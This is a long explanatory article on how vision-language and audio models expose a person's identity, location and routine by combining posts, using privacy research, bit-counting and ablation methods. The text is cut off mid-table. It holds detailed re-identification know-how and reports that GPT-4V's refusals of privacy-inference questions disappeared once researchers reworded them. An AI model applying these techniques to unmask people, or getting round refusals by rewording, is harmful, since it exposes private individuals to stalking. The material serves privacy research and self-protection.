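# How combining images with text or speech exposes identity, location and activity

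## What a single photo, text or recording gives away

Multimodal AI models reason over pictures, text and sound together. Each kind of input is a modality, and a model that handles images and text is a vision-language model (VLM). These models matter for privacy because they can work out things a person never stated, such as a home district, a job, a weekly routine or, occasionally, a name. One careless post is sometimes enough, but in other cases every post looks harmless and the exposure comes from fusion, which means using evidence from two or more modalities to reach one conclusion.

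Suppose a woman posts under a pseudonym. On Monday she uploads a photo of a cake on her windowsill, with a tram stop and a church tower blurred in the background. On Wednesday she writes "last night shift on the ward, choir tomorrow". On Thursday evening she tells a joke in an eight-second voice message. Her accent is from a region several hundred kilometres away, and people are warming up their voices behind her. Thousands of flats overlook a tram stop and a church, and many people work nights on a ward or have left that region. But few hospital workers with that accent live near that stop and sing on Thursdays, and if a local choir has a captioned group photo on its website, that may narrow the candidates to one person.

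### What each kind of material carries

A photo records everything in the frame, including details its owner never noticed. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) describes a research system that measures how much a person's public posts leak. The system begins by sorting every image into coarse types, which include ID cards, landmarks, workplaces, vehicles, navigation screens, hospitals, schools and signs, but also food, pets and plain backgrounds. This sorting takes little computation and helps the system choose which images to examine more closely.

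Text can reveal names, family relations, times and plans that pictures often don't show. A photo of a suitcase, for example, doesn't show that its owner will be away until the 14th. A caption can also clarify an ambiguous picture. A photo of a hospital corridor could come from a patient, a visitor or a nurse, and a three-word caption may be enough to tell which.

All of this also applies to the words in a recording, which adds the speaker's voice, accent and background sound. Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) lists speech recognition in 113 languages and dialects for an Alibaba model that handles text, images, audio and video. A model that can transcribe a dialect has learned at least something about how it sounds, though identifying where the speaker comes from is a different task.

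Files and posts also have data attached to them, called metadata. A photo file can hold the GPS coordinates and the minute of capture, and a post usually shows when it went up. The coordinates are the first thing to check because they give the location without any inference.

### How a model takes in pictures and sound

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. For the model to handle images too, engineers have to turn them into vectors of the same length.

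Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the usual three-part design. An image encoder, a neural network already trained on many pictures, divides the photo into small patches and produces vectors describing them. A small connecting network then compresses each two-by-two block of these vectors into one "visual token" of the length the language model requires. The third part is the language model. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that the previous generation, Qwen2.5-VL, places the image vectors in the language model's input like those of any other token.

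The model then applies attention. For each token, it scores how relevant every earlier token is, converts the scores into weights, and mixes in those tokens' content according to the weights. When a caption follows a photo, the vector for "ward" can therefore take in content from the patches that show a lanyard or a uniform. The model repeats this over dozens of layers.

To teach Qwen3-VL to connect images with text, its developers first trained only the connecting network, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and text-reading examples. They then trained all three parts together. The training material covered landmarks, vehicles, food and everyday objects, and 30 million samples taught the model to read text in real-world images. The developers wanted a model that can read menus and forms, but it can also use that skill to read a street sign behind someone in a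 photo.

Sound enters the model in much the same way. Qwen3.5-Omni converts a recording into a chart of how much energy each pitch band holds over time, and an audio encoder turns that chart into one vector for roughly every 160 milliseconds. The eight-second joke becomes about 50 vectors. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version without encoders, which feeds raw 40-millisecond slices of sound and square patches of pixels through a lightweight projection into the language model. In both designs the language model receives a representation of the sound itself instead of a transcript, so information about an accent or a choir in the background could reach it.

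*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) examines where this Gemma model combines speech with text and images. The researchers ran 1,000 spoken sentences through the model alongside different texts and pictures, and compared the internal representations layer by layer. Up to layer 12 of 48, the representation of the speech barely changed with the accompanying text or picture. After that, it varied with the context. On 1,142 questions designed to need both a picture and a sound clip, processing the modalities separately through the early layers did not reduce accuracy. The pattern varies between models. In a second model, Inkling-Small, context barely affected the audio representations until the last layer.

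The model combines fairly finished descriptions of each input, so the inputs don't have to match at the level of pixels or sound waves. It can combine a tower in Monday's photo with an accent in Thursday's clip if someone gives it both posts and its early layers preserve both details.

### Inferring a fact, finding a person, joining two records

Attribute inference means working out a personal fact that nobody stated. For example, an observer can infer a hospital job from the phrase "night shift on the ward". The practice is older than VLMs. *Who Can See Through You?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which a recommender system inferred users' gender from their film ratings alone.

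Re-identification means linking unnamed data to a particular person. In the invented case, this happens when the observer matches the pseudonymous account to a named singer in the choir photo.

Linkage means establishing that two records concern the same person or place, which can be done without knowing the person's name. If the woman also keeps an anonymous running diary that includes the same church tower, an observer can link the two accounts and add her jogging times to what the first revealed.

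Models with search tools can also expose people with hardly any inference, by collecting facts that are already public but scattered. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) call this aggregation and distinguish it from attribute inference in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*. In their example, ChatGPT's research mode found the name of someone's cat, a common answer to password-recovery questions, in a comment in a web page's code. They also sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Only 5.8% dealt with attribute inference and 0.2% with aggregation.

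Re-identification seldom needs a unique clue. A quasi-identifier is a fact that names nobody but helps single a person out when joined with others, such as an occupation or a tram stop. The anonymity set is the group of people who still fit everything known about the target, and each reliable new clue can shrink it. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photo with a patient's wristband, a clinic room number and a distinctive treatment device. None of these identifies the patient alone, but together they may leave only a few candidates, and an appointment list could then show which one is the patient. The paper also repeats the well-known figure that postal code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population.

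Tsaprazlis and colleagues sort what a picture can reveal into four levels of privacy risk. The highest level covers details that identify someone on their own, such as a recognisable face or a passport number. The second covers details that become harmful when linked to a little other data, such as a full name or a diagnosis. The third covers age, gender, occupation, activities and hints of location, which pose a risk only when they accumulate. The lowest covers belongings, home interiors, bystanders and metadata, though this level suits a camera model better than GPS coordinates.

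The levels make a useful checklist. The paper's severity score, based on these levels, is less useful for judging whether someone can be found, because one item from a higher level always outweighs any number from lower levels. A photo showing only a common full name scores above one showing postal code, birth date and gender, even though those three together would identify most Americans. The score also reflects how sensitive a fact is, which is separate from whether it helps someone find the person.

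### Who is looking

What a single photo, text or recording exposes depends on the observer's goal, abilities and other data, which are the three things Tsaprazlis and colleagues use to describe an observer. For example, a police force with a face database can identify people whom a stranger cannot.

For most purposes, the relevant observer is a stranger, former partner, recruiter or member of a group chat who sees what someone has posted publicly or shared with them, without breaking into anything. This person has ordinary tools, such as a commercial or freely downloadable AI model, a search engine and online maps. In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024), Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues assumed an observer with even fewer tools, who can only send images and questions to a model. In *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025), Liu, Zhang and colleagues also include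 apps that take photos from users' albums and thieves who breach cloud storage. Those dangers are real, but being careful about what one posts does little to prevent them.

Ordinary people already use AI to work out where a photo was taken. Mireshghallah and Li describe how, in April 2025, social media users made a game of uploading photos of dim bars and random street corners to ChatGPT, which often named the place correctly.

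### The 2024 study

In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer people's age, gender or location from their online comments with close to human accuracy. Tömekçe and colleagues, a group at ETH Zurich that included Staab, later asked whether models could do the same with ordinary photos.

The researchers took images from Reddit, where people post under pseudonyms, and favoured pictures without people in them, such as bedrooms and kitchens. They labelled each image by hand, using only the picture and, where needed, a web search. They then read the poster's last 100 comments and dropped any label that the comments contradicted. This left 554 labels for eight attributes. Fan and colleagues put the number of images at about 280. The set is not public, to protect the posters' privacy.

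Seven models answered one question at a time. GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model of the period, got 77.6% right, and the best freely downloadable model reached 66.4%. GPT-4V's results varied a good deal by attribute:

| Attribute | Labels | GPT-4V accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 128 | 94.5% |
| Place of residence | 77 | 87.0% |
| Place shown in the image | 92 | 79.3% |
| Education | 36 | 77.8% |
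| Occupation | 31 | 77.4% |
| Age | 82 | 74.4% |
| Marital status | 26 | 69.2% |
| Income | 82 | 46.3% |

The researchers kept only attributes that a patient human had already managed to infer, which excluded photos with nothing to find. The headline number therefore does not mean that three in four photos reveal something about their owner. The location scores are also generous, since naming the right country counted as correct. When the answer had to be as precise as the label, which was often a state or city, accuracy for residence fell to 58.4%, and letting the model zoom in on details added 6.5 points.

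Other results hold up better. GPT-4V still scored 76.4% on pictures with no part of a person in them, which is evidence against classing home interiors as harmless. In one example, the model inferred from a Green Bay Packers logo on a dormitory wall that the occupant lived in Wisconsin. This is likely but not certain, since Packers fans live elsewhere too. Safeguards were weak. GPT-4V refused 54.5% of plainly worded questions, but none after the researchers reworded them. Many people's privacy had depended on nobody putting in the hours to make such inferences, and the model greatly reduces the time needed. Human labelling took about 40 hours and cost $1,400, while GPT-4V took five minutes and cost $12.

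The study covers only pictures. The researchers used the comments only to check their labels, so the results don't show how much a caption would have added.

### What has changed since

GPT-4V is several generations old, and the tools available to models have changed as much as the models themselves. *Not Where You Think* (2026) describes current reasoning models that compare hypotheses over many steps, searching the web along the way. In the 2024 set, the human labeller had to search online for 133 of the 554 labels, but the models could not search.

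Researchers have also tested collections of photos. Liu and colleagues asked 251 volunteers for ten photos each and the correct answers for 12 personal attributes, from age and occupation to personality type. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 79.7% when asked to infer the attributes in a single request. A multi-step system built on the same model, which examined the photos one by one and then in groups of three, scored 90.5%, compared with 75.5% for human volunteers using search engines. With a single request, the model's score rose from 62.2% with five photos to 79.7% with ten and 80.1% with eleven. These figures are not directly comparable with the 77.6% from 2024, because the volunteers chose photos that subtly reflected their own attributes, nearly correct answers earned partial credit, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the vaguer answers.

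*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) compared six models on synthetic material, first with text alone and then with images added. The images helped most with visible traits such as sex and appearance, but for a few attributes they made little difference or lowered the score. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested more than 50 VLMs on linking facts about individuals across images and text, and concludes that reasoning contributes more to the risk than perception does. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025) examines everyday videos of the kind that phones and smart glasses record.

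Some facts remain hard to infer. *PriMobiBench* (2026) tested how well five models could profile a phone's owner from what appears on the screen. The models were reliable on attributes with an explicit visual cue but much weaker on social and behavioural ones. The best model, GPT-5-mini, got 69.5% of the profile right. Results improved when the researchers gave the models the same material five times and left the earlier answers in the conversation.

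## How combining them narrows down a person or place

No single post identifies the hospital worker in the invented case, but an observer who has all her posts can narrow down who she is through four kinds of reasoning. Intersection keeps only the people who fit every clue. Disambiguation uses one source to clarify what another means. Linkage joins two records that share a face, an object or a phrase. Verification tests a guess from one source against another. Real cases usually mix the four, and each is prone to different errors.

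### Counting who is left

The best-known case of identifying someone by combining records did not involve AI. The agency that buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees gave researchers the medical records of about 135,000 employees and relatives, and sold a copy to industry, because it believed the records were anonymous. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, describes buying the Cambridge voter list for twenty dollars and looking for William Weld, the governor at the time. Six voters had his birth date. Three were men, and only one of those men lived in his postal code. The medical records also listed birth date, sex and postal code, so anyone with both lists could find the governor's diagnoses and medication.

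The same counting works for posts, even though they don't come with a list of candidates. Suppose the hospital worker lives in a town of 1,000,000 people. Her photo points to a neighbourhood where 0.5% of residents live, her text to a kind of job that 1% have, and her voice message to an accent that 10% share. If the clues are independent, meaning that one doesn't change how likely the others are, the observer can multiply these shares.

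| Clue | Share who fit | People left | Bits gained | Bits still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1,000,000 | | 19.93 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.5% | 5,000 | 7.64 | 12.29 |
| Job | 1% | 50 | 6.64 | 5.64 |
| Accent | 10% | 5 | 3.32 | 2.32 |

The last two columns show the same calculation in bits. Each bit halves the number of candidates. According to EFF, an American digital rights group, a fact that is true of a share *p* of the population is worth −log₂(*p*) bits. Finding one person among a million takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits. The three clues supply 17.6, and the missing 2.3 bits correspond to the five people left. Bits are convenient because you can add them instead of multiplying shares, and they make it easy to see which clue narrows the search most.

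Combining clues narrows down a place in the same way. In a town with 300 tram stops, a church tower in a photo might be visible from 30 of them, and only six of those might be near a bakery like the one the caption mentions.

A clue's precision matters as much as its subject. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) recalculated the share of Americans singled out by postal code, birth date and gender, previously put at 87%. Golle got 61% for the 1990 census, which the original figure used, and 63% for the 2000 census, and could not explain the difference from 87%. Golle's figures are safer to use because the paper set out the method so that others could repeat it. With only the month and year of birth, the share fell from 63% to 4.2%. With only the year, it fell to 0.2%, and half of Americans under 50 would share their gender, postal code and birth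 year with about 200 people or more.

A serious weakness of intersection is that one wrong clue rules out the right person. If the observer reads each of three clues correctly 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three are right only 51% of the time. Otherwise, the five remaining candidates match the clues as the observer read them, but none is the right person.

### When clues overlap

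Assuming that the clues are independent simplifies the calculation, but the assumption is often false. Hospital staff, for example, tend to live near hospitals. Suppose that 8% of people in the neighbourhood have the kind of job in question, compared with 1% of the whole town. The job then narrows the 5,000 people to 400, and the accent narrows them to 40. The job now provides only 3.64 bits of information, three fewer than before, and the final group is eight times as large.

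How much a new fact narrows the search depends on the share of the remaining people it fits. EFF illustrates this with star signs. Learning that someone is a Capricorn normally provides 3.58 bits of information, but only 1.63 bits if the observer already knows that the person was born in December, and none if the observer knows their birthday.

Someone whose job, accent and address rarely go together is also easier to find than you would expect from the separate percentages. If only 0.2% of the people in the neighbourhood had that kind of job, the search would narrow to ten people and then to one.

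Nobody outside a census office knows most of these conditional shares, so it is more honest to give a range than a single number. Low Entropy's *Entropy and Privacy Analysis*, a blog post about web privacy, suggests calculating once as if the clues were independent and once as if they were perfectly correlated. In the town, the first calculation gives five people. The second gives 5,000, because it assumes that everyone in the neighbourhood also fits the other two clues. An unusual combination can still match fewer than five people.

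Even a careful estimate of how far combined traits narrow down a person can span a wide range. In *Pseudpocalypse*, the blogger dynomight guessed how much 14 demographic traits would reveal if someone could read them all correctly from a person's writing. The total was between 10.6 and 23.9 bits, depending on how strongly the traits correlate. In a town of a million, 10.6 bits would leave about 640 candidates, while 23.9 bits would be more than enough to single out one person.

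Averages can also hide how much a clue reveals about one person. Low Entropy gives the example of 100 people split into a group of 99 and a group of one. Revealing which group someone belongs to gives away only 0.08 bits of information on average, but 6.64 bits about the person who is alone, which is enough to identify them. People judging their own posts should therefore consider how rare their clues are.

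### What a caption settles

The hospital worker presumably meant Monday's photo to show a cake, and the kitchen in it might be a friend's. A caption reading "finally a kitchen with a view" would imply that the kitchen is hers. Although the caption names no place, a VLM that reads it together with the photo can then treat the blurred tower in the background as evidence of where she lives.

A different caption, "34 and still can't bake", would indicate that the cake is for her 34th birthday. If she posted the photo that day, her age and the posting date together give her full date of birth, which is far more identifying than her age alone, going by Golle's figures.

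*What Your Posts Reveal* gives examples of pictures that are inconclusive on their own. A picture of a campus gate does not prove that the person who posted it studies there, and a picture of a train ticket does not prove where they live. The paper's research system, Argus, therefore records such details but draws no conclusion until it has other posts to combine them with.

Captions can also mislead. People caption photos of airport gates "home sweet home" and post holiday pictures months late. A model that takes these captions literally will infer the wrong place or time with more confidence than it would have had from the photo alone.

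### Joining two records

Linking two records lets an observer use the clues in both together, which can narrow the search more than any single clue, even though the link itself reveals nothing about who the person is. Suppose the clues in one account fit 0.5% of a town of one million people, and those in another fit 0.2%. Separately, they leave 5,000 and 2,000 candidates. If a chipped blue mug appears in both accounts and convinces the observer that they have the same owner, ten candidates remain, assuming the two sets of clues are independent.

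A matching mug is stronger evidence of identity when fewer people own one like it. If one person in 500 owns that model, about 2,000 people in a town of one million do, and the match gives about nine bits of identifying information. A chip of a particular shape on the handle makes the mug much rarer. A face can also be strong evidence if the picture is good enough to compare, and so can an odd phrase that hardly anyone else uses.

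Dynomight calculates how closely two accounts must match before they probably belong to the same person. The calculation assumes that everyone has a random string of zeros and ones, and that the two accounts agree on *K* of these digits. In a population of *N* other people, the probability that at least one stranger also matches is 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᴷ)ᴺ. For a town of a million, that probability is 61% with 20 matching digits and about 0.1% with 30. For the 490 million people in the English-speaking countries, it drops sharply at around 29 digits. The observer needs only a fair idea of how common each feature is, not data about the other people.

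Real features are neither random nor independent, so these numbers illustrate the principle better than they estimate the strength of any actual match. A false match also leads to further errors, because the observer then treats every fact from the wrong account as a fact about the target, and later calculations will look as sound as if the match were correct.

### Checking a guess

Verification helps correct such mistakes. Suppose a photo of white clogs by a door suggests a 20% probability that the account's owner works in a hospital, or odds of 1 to 4. A caption then mentions a night shift. If hospital workers are 12 times as likely as other people to mention one, the odds rise to 3 to 1, or 75%. A week later, the same clogs appear in a restaurant kitchen. If that picture is 30 times as likely to come from someone who doesn't work in a hospital, the odds fall to 1 to 10, or about 9%.

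The calculation only works if each new source is independent of the earlier ones. If a model's guess came from the caption, checking it against the caption adds no evidence. A hashtag that repeats the caption's joke adds none either.

Argus checks its guesses against other posts, maps and web results, and drops a guess or leaves it open when it finds too little evidence. With this step removed, Argus got more attributes at least roughly right, but its exposure score fell. The score weights precise answers and sensitive facts more heavily, which suggests that checking helps mainly with the details that do the most harm.

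### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

In the town example each clue contributes something of its own. Two sources can also repeat each other, or reveal a fact only when someone puts them side by side. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced a way to separate these cases. It builds on mutual information, written *I*, which is the number of bits by which a source reduces the uncertainty about a question on average. Redundant information (*R*) is available from either source, unique information (*U*) from only one of them, and synergistic information (*S*) from neither alone but from both together. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) states the relations in their current form, which for a photo and a caption are:

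- *I*(photo and caption; answer) = *R* + *U*(photo) + *U*(caption) + *S*
- *I*(photo; answer) = *R* + *U*(photo)
- *I*(caption; answer) = *R* + *U*(caption)

Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, illustrate the three kinds with small logic circuits, which translate easily into posts:

| What the observer wants to know | Photo alone | Caption alone | Both | Kind |
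|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two districts she lives in; photo and caption both show it | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
| Which of two districts and which of two jobs; the photo shows one and the caption the other | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | Unique |
| Whether she lives north or south of the centre; see below | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | Synergistic |

For the last row, imagine a photo, taken in the town centre, of the train she is about to board. The train is either northbound or southbound, the caption is either "going home" or "leaving home for the weekend", and all four pairs are equally likely. The example only works if "leaving home" means travelling directly away from the side of town where she lives. She then lives in the north if the train is northbound and the caption is "going home", or if the train is southbound and the caption is "leaving home for the weekend". With either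 of the other two pairs, she lives in the south.

Before seeing the photo or caption, the observer has two equally likely answers, north and south, which is one bit of uncertainty. The photo of the northbound train alone leaves both equally likely, so it provides 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The caption alone also provides 0 bits. Together they leave no uncertainty and provide 1 − 0 = 1 bit, all of it synergistic, meaning that it comes only from the combination. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or (XOR).

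The distinction matters when deciding which post to delete. Removing one of two redundant sources changes nothing, because the other still gives the same information. Removing a source with unique information takes away only that information. In a purely synergistic pair, removing either half removes everything the two reveal together. Griffith and Koch add two complications. Deleting one half doesn't help if a copy exists elsewhere, and the combination no longer matters if a third source, such as a caption naming the district, gives the answer outright.

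Most exposure through intersection needs no synergy at all. Unique facts pile up until few people are left, and that is dangerous enough.

Outside such clean cases, the amount of synergy depends on how it is defined. For the table's second row, Williams and Beer's measure gives one redundant bit and one synergistic bit when it should give two unique bits, because it compares only how much each source reveals, not whether they reveal the same thing. When the question is whether two independent conditions both hold, Griffith and Koch could only place the synergy between 0.19 and 0.5 bits.

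*Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used a later definition to measure real data. In a well-known set of questions about pictures, 75% of the information was synergistic, as one would expect when the question means little without the picture. An example closer to privacy used data from the phones of 17 adolescents who had agreed to take part. The researchers compared what the participants typed and how they typed it with the mood they reported each morning, and estimated 0.40 bits of synergy, 0.12 of redundancy and 0.04 of unique information. The words and the typing rhythm therefore revealed mood mostly in combination, at least in this small group. The exact values should be treated with some caution, because on artificial data with 0.56 bits of pure synergy, the same team's estimators found only about 0.15, though they did identify synergy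 as the main component.

### Three ways to combine the evidence

Whether a system picks up synergy depends on where in the process the sources meet.

The simplest design analyses each source separately and merges the conclusions at the end. For example, one program estimates a location from the photo, another estimates it from the text, and a third step averages or adds their scores. This works well for intersection, where each source rules people out by itself. It fails on the train example because both programs correctly give each option a 50% chance, and averaging or adding those scores can't identify the right one. It also tends to treat overlapping clues, such as December and Capricorn, as unrelated and count them twice.

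Joint attention over all inputs avoids the first problem, since the model can interpret "going home" in the light of the train's direction. Liang and colleagues compared ten designs of small models trained for each task. Adding up separate analyses captured 0.09 bits of synergy on average, while a transformer that attends across modalities captured 0.29. On data built to be synergistic, the additive design was 66% accurate and the transformer 72%. For redundant information, the additive design did slightly better, with 0.48 bits against 0.40. These models are tiny by today's standards, so the ranking is more informative than the numbers. Standard fusion methods still struggle to capture synergy between signals such as heart rhythm and brain activity, according to *BioSync* (2026), a paper on wearable sensors.

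Joint attention can only use the information that the encoders pass on. Image encoders are commonly trained with contrastive learning, which teaches them to give a picture and its caption similar representations. According to *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), an overview of the field, this training works less well when more of the useful information is in only one of the two modalities. This may protect people a little, because captions rarely mention background details such as a tram stop. Liu and colleagues also note that VLMs miss fine details and struggle to reason across many images. Their own system did best when it compared photos in groups of three.

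The third design is an agent, a model that works in several steps and can call tools. It turns the images into text notes and reasons over them. In Liu and colleagues' system, a VLM describes the photos, and a language model combines the descriptions, lists the attributes it can't yet infer and sends questions about them back to the VLM. Argus starts with a short description of every image and keeps its guesses and evidence in a linked record, so that it can use an old clue again when a later post makes it relevant. Notes take up much less space than images, so this design suits long posting histories.

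The weak point of this method is the written description. If it reads "cake on a windowsill, street outside", it leaves out the church tower, and nothing tells the reasoning model that a detail is missing. An invented detail can also go undetected. Liu and colleagues' follow-up questions help only when the system detects a gap. If the language model has already given an answer for every attribute, even a wrong one, it generates no further questions.

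An observer can also mix the designs, for example by having a VLM process each photo with its caption before writing the note. Even if one system misses a clue, another may therefore detect it.

### A framework for combined risk

Exact counts are rarely available for a photo, so the framework by Tsaprazlis and colleagues replaces them with a series of questions. The user asks them in order, and the first "yes" places a detail on one of the four levels. The levels also reflect how much outside information an observer would need:

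| Level | Question | Examples | What else the observer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does it permanently belong to one person and identify them by itself? | Recognisable face, fingerprint, passport number, distinctive tattoo | Nothing |
| 2 | Does it refer to a particular person or reveal something sensitive? | Full name, licence plate, diagnosis, religion, disability | A little linking data |
| 3 | Can it help to identify or profile someone in combination? | Age, occupation, city, hobbies | Several other sources |
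| 4 | Is it harmless in itself but possibly private in context? | Home interior, expensive watch, bystanders | Not enough in any realistic case |

Level 2 contains two different kinds of information: labels that point to someone, such as a licence plate, and sensitive facts that harm nobody until an observer connects them to a person. The "nothing" on level 1 also needs qualifying, because a stranger's face identifies someone only if the observer knows the person or has another picture to compare.

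The framework draws on k-anonymity, Sweeney's rule for releasing tables of personal data. A table satisfies the rule if every combination of quasi-identifiers occurs at least *k* times. With *k* = 2, every row shares its birth year, gender and shortened postal code with at least one other row. Tsaprazlis and colleagues keep the principle that columns harmless on their own can jointly identify someone, but they can't offer the same guarantee. Sweeney assumes that the data holder knows which columns an outsider could match with other records, whereas someone who posts a photo has no columns to inspect and may not have noticed the tower.

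Without a table there is also nothing to count, so the framework's severity score gives fixed points of 330 for a level 1 detail, 30 for level 2, 5 for level 3 and 1 for level 4. All details on a level count the same, so in the town example the neighbourhood and the accent would each earn five points, although the neighbourhood is worth more than twice as many bits. The paper acknowledges this simplification, and that some combinations may be far more revealing than others. A full name outscores the combination of postal code, birth date and gender when all three are on level 3, as in the paper's illustration of that level. But the paper's labelling questions put birth dates on level 2, which makes the combination score higher than the name.

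K-anonymity doesn't hide a trait that everyone in a group shares, and the same problem applies to posts. In Sweeney's example table, two women share the same quasi-identifiers, as the rule requires, and both have hypertension. An observer who knows that a woman is one of the two learns her diagnosis without finding out which row is hers. Likewise, if all five remaining candidates in the town work at the same hospital, an observer learns the person's employer without learning their name.

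Tsaprazlis and colleagues also tested whether eight VLMs judge combined risk as the framework does, using 6,736 images. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2 scored the images 0.20 too low on average and Gemini 3 Flash 0.17 too low. When the researchers put the four levels into the prompt, the gaps shrank to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and almost zero for Gemini 3 Flash. The reference scores rest on labels from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the test measures agreement with the framework more than real danger. The models recognised faces and identity documents as serious risks but tended to score combinations, such as a location clue plus demographic details, too low. When told to treat all faces as perfectly anonymised, Gemini 3 Flash often gave medical scenes a score near zero. A chatbot asked whether a photo is safe to post may therefore give false reassurance when the risk comes from a combination of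 details.

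## How to test whether the combination causes the leak

To test whether the combination causes the leak, researchers ask the model the same question several times, each time with a different part of the material removed. Suppose a VLM is given the hospital worker's photo and caption together and names her district correctly. It may have needed both, but the tram stop or the caption may have been enough on its own, or the model may have guessed the largest district in town. She needs to know which, because what she should change depends on it.

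### The runs to compare

Before the test, the tester writes down which facts the model has to infer, the correct answers, and how precise each answer has to be. Someone who decides this afterwards can pick an inference that looks impressive, or accept the name of a country when the question was about a street. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* describes early trials that had no fixed list of attributes. A model might name five attributes for one image and thirteen for another, some of them speculative, so the researchers could not compare results fairly. It also helps to include facts that the material doesn't reveal, to measure how often the model invents an answer.

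The same model then answers the same questions under five conditions:

| What the model receives | Where a correct answer can come from |
|---|---|
| Question only | Guessing, stereotypes or memory |
| Photo only | All of the above, or the photo |
| Text or audio only | All of the above except the photo, or the text or audio |
| Both | Any of these, or the combination |
| Photo with someone else's caption | The photo, or the mere presence of some text |

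The question-only run measures how often the model can guess the answer from the question alone. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the colour of a pavement, where "grey" is a good guess without the picture. Questions about people have the same problem. A model that assumes every nurse is a woman will usually be right, even with no evidence about the particular nurse.

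Models can also answer from memory. *Beyond Visual Evidence* (2026), a study of models that read documents, tests for this by asking the same question with images that lack valid evidence. If the model still produces private details, they must come from its training data or from patterns it learned about how names, numbers and form fields go together.

The single-source runs are valid only if each one excludes information from other sources. A caption printed across the photo, a place name in the file name or GPS coordinates in the metadata would add such information to the photo-only run. For a recording, a run on the transcript alone can also separate what the person says from how they sound.

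The last condition, the mismatched caption, is easy to leave out, but any text next to a photo may change how a model behaves, for example by making it use more detail from the photo or answer more readily. If a stranger's caption improves the answers as much as the person's own, the content of the caption isn't the cause. In *GeoPID*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this idea to measure synergy in VLMs. They shuffled the images several times while keeping the texts and correct answers in place, so that no original pair remained. They counted as synergy only the information that correct pairs provided beyond the average for mismatched pairs.

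Kim and colleagues looked for this difference in a part of the model's internal representations that the picture and text don't account for. The control shows less with plain accuracy scores, because a caption that names the district outright will also do better than a stranger's caption, even if the model doesn't combine it with the photo. A stranger's caption can also mislead the model, for example if it is a greeting from Oslo under a photo of Lisbon. The gap between the two captions then exaggerates how much the real one adds, so the tester still has to compare both results with the photo-only run.

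### Comparing with the single-modality oracle

Fusion gain is how much better a model does with all modalities than with the best single one. Suppose it gets 40 of 100 facts right from photos alone, 35 from captions alone and 60 from both together. The fusion gain is 20 facts, but the model may not have combined anything, because the photos and captions may reveal different facts. If it gets the same 15 facts right in both single-source runs, those runs cover 40 + 35 − 15 = 60 facts between them, which could account for the whole gain. If the overlap is 30 facts, the single-source runs cover only 45, so the model got at least 15 facts right only when it had both sources.

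This total is the single-modality oracle, a baseline that counts a question as solved if any one modality alone solves it. Real observers don't have this oracle, because when the photo and caption suggest different answers, they don't know which is right. A joint score between the best single modality and the oracle can therefore mean that having both sources helps an observer, perhaps just by showing which guess to trust.

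The oracle also gets two attempts at every question, so lucky guesses raise its score when there are few possible answers. If a model guesses someone's sex at random, it is right half the time in each run, and the oracle scores 75% because it needs only one of the two runs to be right. Lucky guesses hardly affect the score for street names. Running every condition several times shows how much of a result is due to chance.

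The joint run can beat the oracle without synergy in the strict sense. The hospital worker's photo reveals her neighbourhood and her text reveals her job. Each is unique information, but neither identifies her alone, so the test would count her name as a fact that only the joint run can find. That is the right result for someone deciding what to delete, because removing either post makes her harder to identify.

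The result also depends on which model is tested. Zhang and colleagues warn that a question can seem to need both picture and text because the model understands molecular diagrams poorly, when a better model would need only the picture. Similarly, a weak VLM might recognise the church tower only after a caption names the region. Deleting the caption would then protect the hospital worker from that model, but not from one that recognises the tower without it.

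Results for individual questions are much less reliable than averages. Zhang and colleagues asked people to label 3,000 questions according to whether the answer came from the picture, the text, either one, or only the two together. They then ran a pool of models on the questions with neither the picture nor the text, with each alone, and with both. Classifying each question directly from the differences in accuracy matched the human label only 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Their own method, which also estimates how the information is spread across picture and text, reached 61.3%. The human labels depend partly on what the labellers happened to know, so some of the disagreement may come from the labels rather than the models. Even so, one changed answer is weak evidence for someone testing a few of their own posts.

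### A test with sound and video

*OmniReasoning* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,150 questions about videos. In one example, someone mentions a mother's age and a calendar shows the date. The model has to work out her birth year and compare it with the year engraved inside a ring. It needs the sound for the age and the picture for the date and the engraving.

Earlier audio-visual benchmarks often don't require the audio. In four of them, a model without sound correctly answered between 44.9% and 68.8% of the questions. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model combines modalities.

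For the 750 questions about events within a video, Lin and colleagues ran three models with both inputs, with video alone and with audio alone. Accuracy was 42.3–50.1% with both, 10.9–14.9% with video and 16.3–20.4% with audio. They then compared each model's joint score with its own oracle on the same questions:

| Model | Question type | Both | Oracle | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
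| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Multiple choice | 42.7% | 32.3% | 10.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Open | 41.9% | 16.3% | 25.6 |
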